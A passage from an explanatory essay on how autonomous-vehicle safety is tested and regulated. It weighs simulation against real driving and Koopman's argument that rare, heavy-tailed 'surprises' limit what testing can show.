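In the United States, federal regulators get much of their evidence only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA requires companies to file recall reports and to report crashes involving their automated cars, including any with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even with better tests, so they recommended combining pilot projects with rules that regulators revise on a schedule as evidence accumulates.

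### Surprises that nobody listed

A simulator can give extra weight only to events it can represent. O'Kelly and colleagues' highway experiment had six vehicles and no pedestrians, so a child could not appear in it however many drives they ran. They estimated the probability of danger from those vehicles, and the probability of any other danger has to be estimated another way. Reconstructed crashes and track tests have the same limit, since they cover only what has already happened or what someone thought to include.

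In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that the rare events missing from training data may be too dangerous to ignore. He compares the data to a million lottery tickets, which would give a good picture of the small prizes but would probably include no million-dollar prize. Severe crashes are similarly likely to be missing from the data.

Suppose a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and its engineers permanently fix every kind they meet. After 100 million miles, they will have seen about 100 surprises. If there are ten equally common kinds, the engineers have almost certainly fixed them all. If there are 100,000, they have fixed about 100, and the danger has fallen by 0.1%. Koopman calls a distribution with so many rare kinds *heavy-tailed*.

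Many of the surprises he has in mind involve ordinary things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign may be about to cross, and the car should go once the way is clear. But if the person is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, they are probably a road worker, and the car should wait until they turn the sign round. A test list could include people, poles and stop signs without testing whether the car can tell these two situations apart.

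Attempts to correct a system after a surprise may also fail, and Koopman gives the example of Waymo and the school buses. He suspects that large networks trained as a single unit are particularly hard to correct. He also treats every mistake not caused by faulty equipment as a sign of missing training data. This is too broad, because a design review could have found Uber's one-second braking delay without any new data.

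Companies handle many surprises by having remote staff advise the car. Koopman doesn't object to this, but he regards it as an admission that the software can't manage alone. Tests therefore have to check whether the car recognises that it needs help, and whether the remote assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to act, and gives the right answer. A simulation that tests only the software would have missed the assistant's wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

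O'Kelly and colleagues, who defend simulation, call real driving "still in some sense a gold standard", but it endangers the public. Formal proofs of safety avoid that danger, but they require an exact definition of safe behaviour and quickly become too complex to compute. Simulation can test a complete system while avoiding both problems. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the search can still find dangerous situations for engineers to fix even if the traffic model has the wrong probabilities. This is a good reason to use simulation to find faults, but the estimated crash rate is still only as accurate as the traffic model.

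Waymo partly addresses the lack of rare events in ordinary test miles by using its world model to simulate a wider range of situations, but someone still has to request a specific event, such as a flood or an encounter with an elephant. The system also needs to control the simulated car during these tests. An open-loop test, which compares a system's outputs with recorded driving without letting it drive, ranked a version of ChauffeurNet that drove worse above one that drove better.

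The two sides disagree more about how heavy the tail is than about whether simulation is useful. Engineers could get some evidence about the tail by tracking what share of a fleet's incidents are of a kind they have never seen. If the engineers in the example recorded the 100 incidents without fixing anything, nearly all would be repeats with ten kinds of surprise, and nearly all would be new with 100,000 kinds.

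Engineers could also check how many real incidents their simulator could have represented before they happened. If it could have represented all of the last 30, the reasoning behind Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of such incidents are ones it couldn't represent. The check works only if the engineers decide what the simulator covers before they see the incidents, and they can learn little from it about crashes much rarer or more severe than those 30. Koopman asks whether companies can handle enough surprises for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks that point is easily a decade away, if they can reach it at all.
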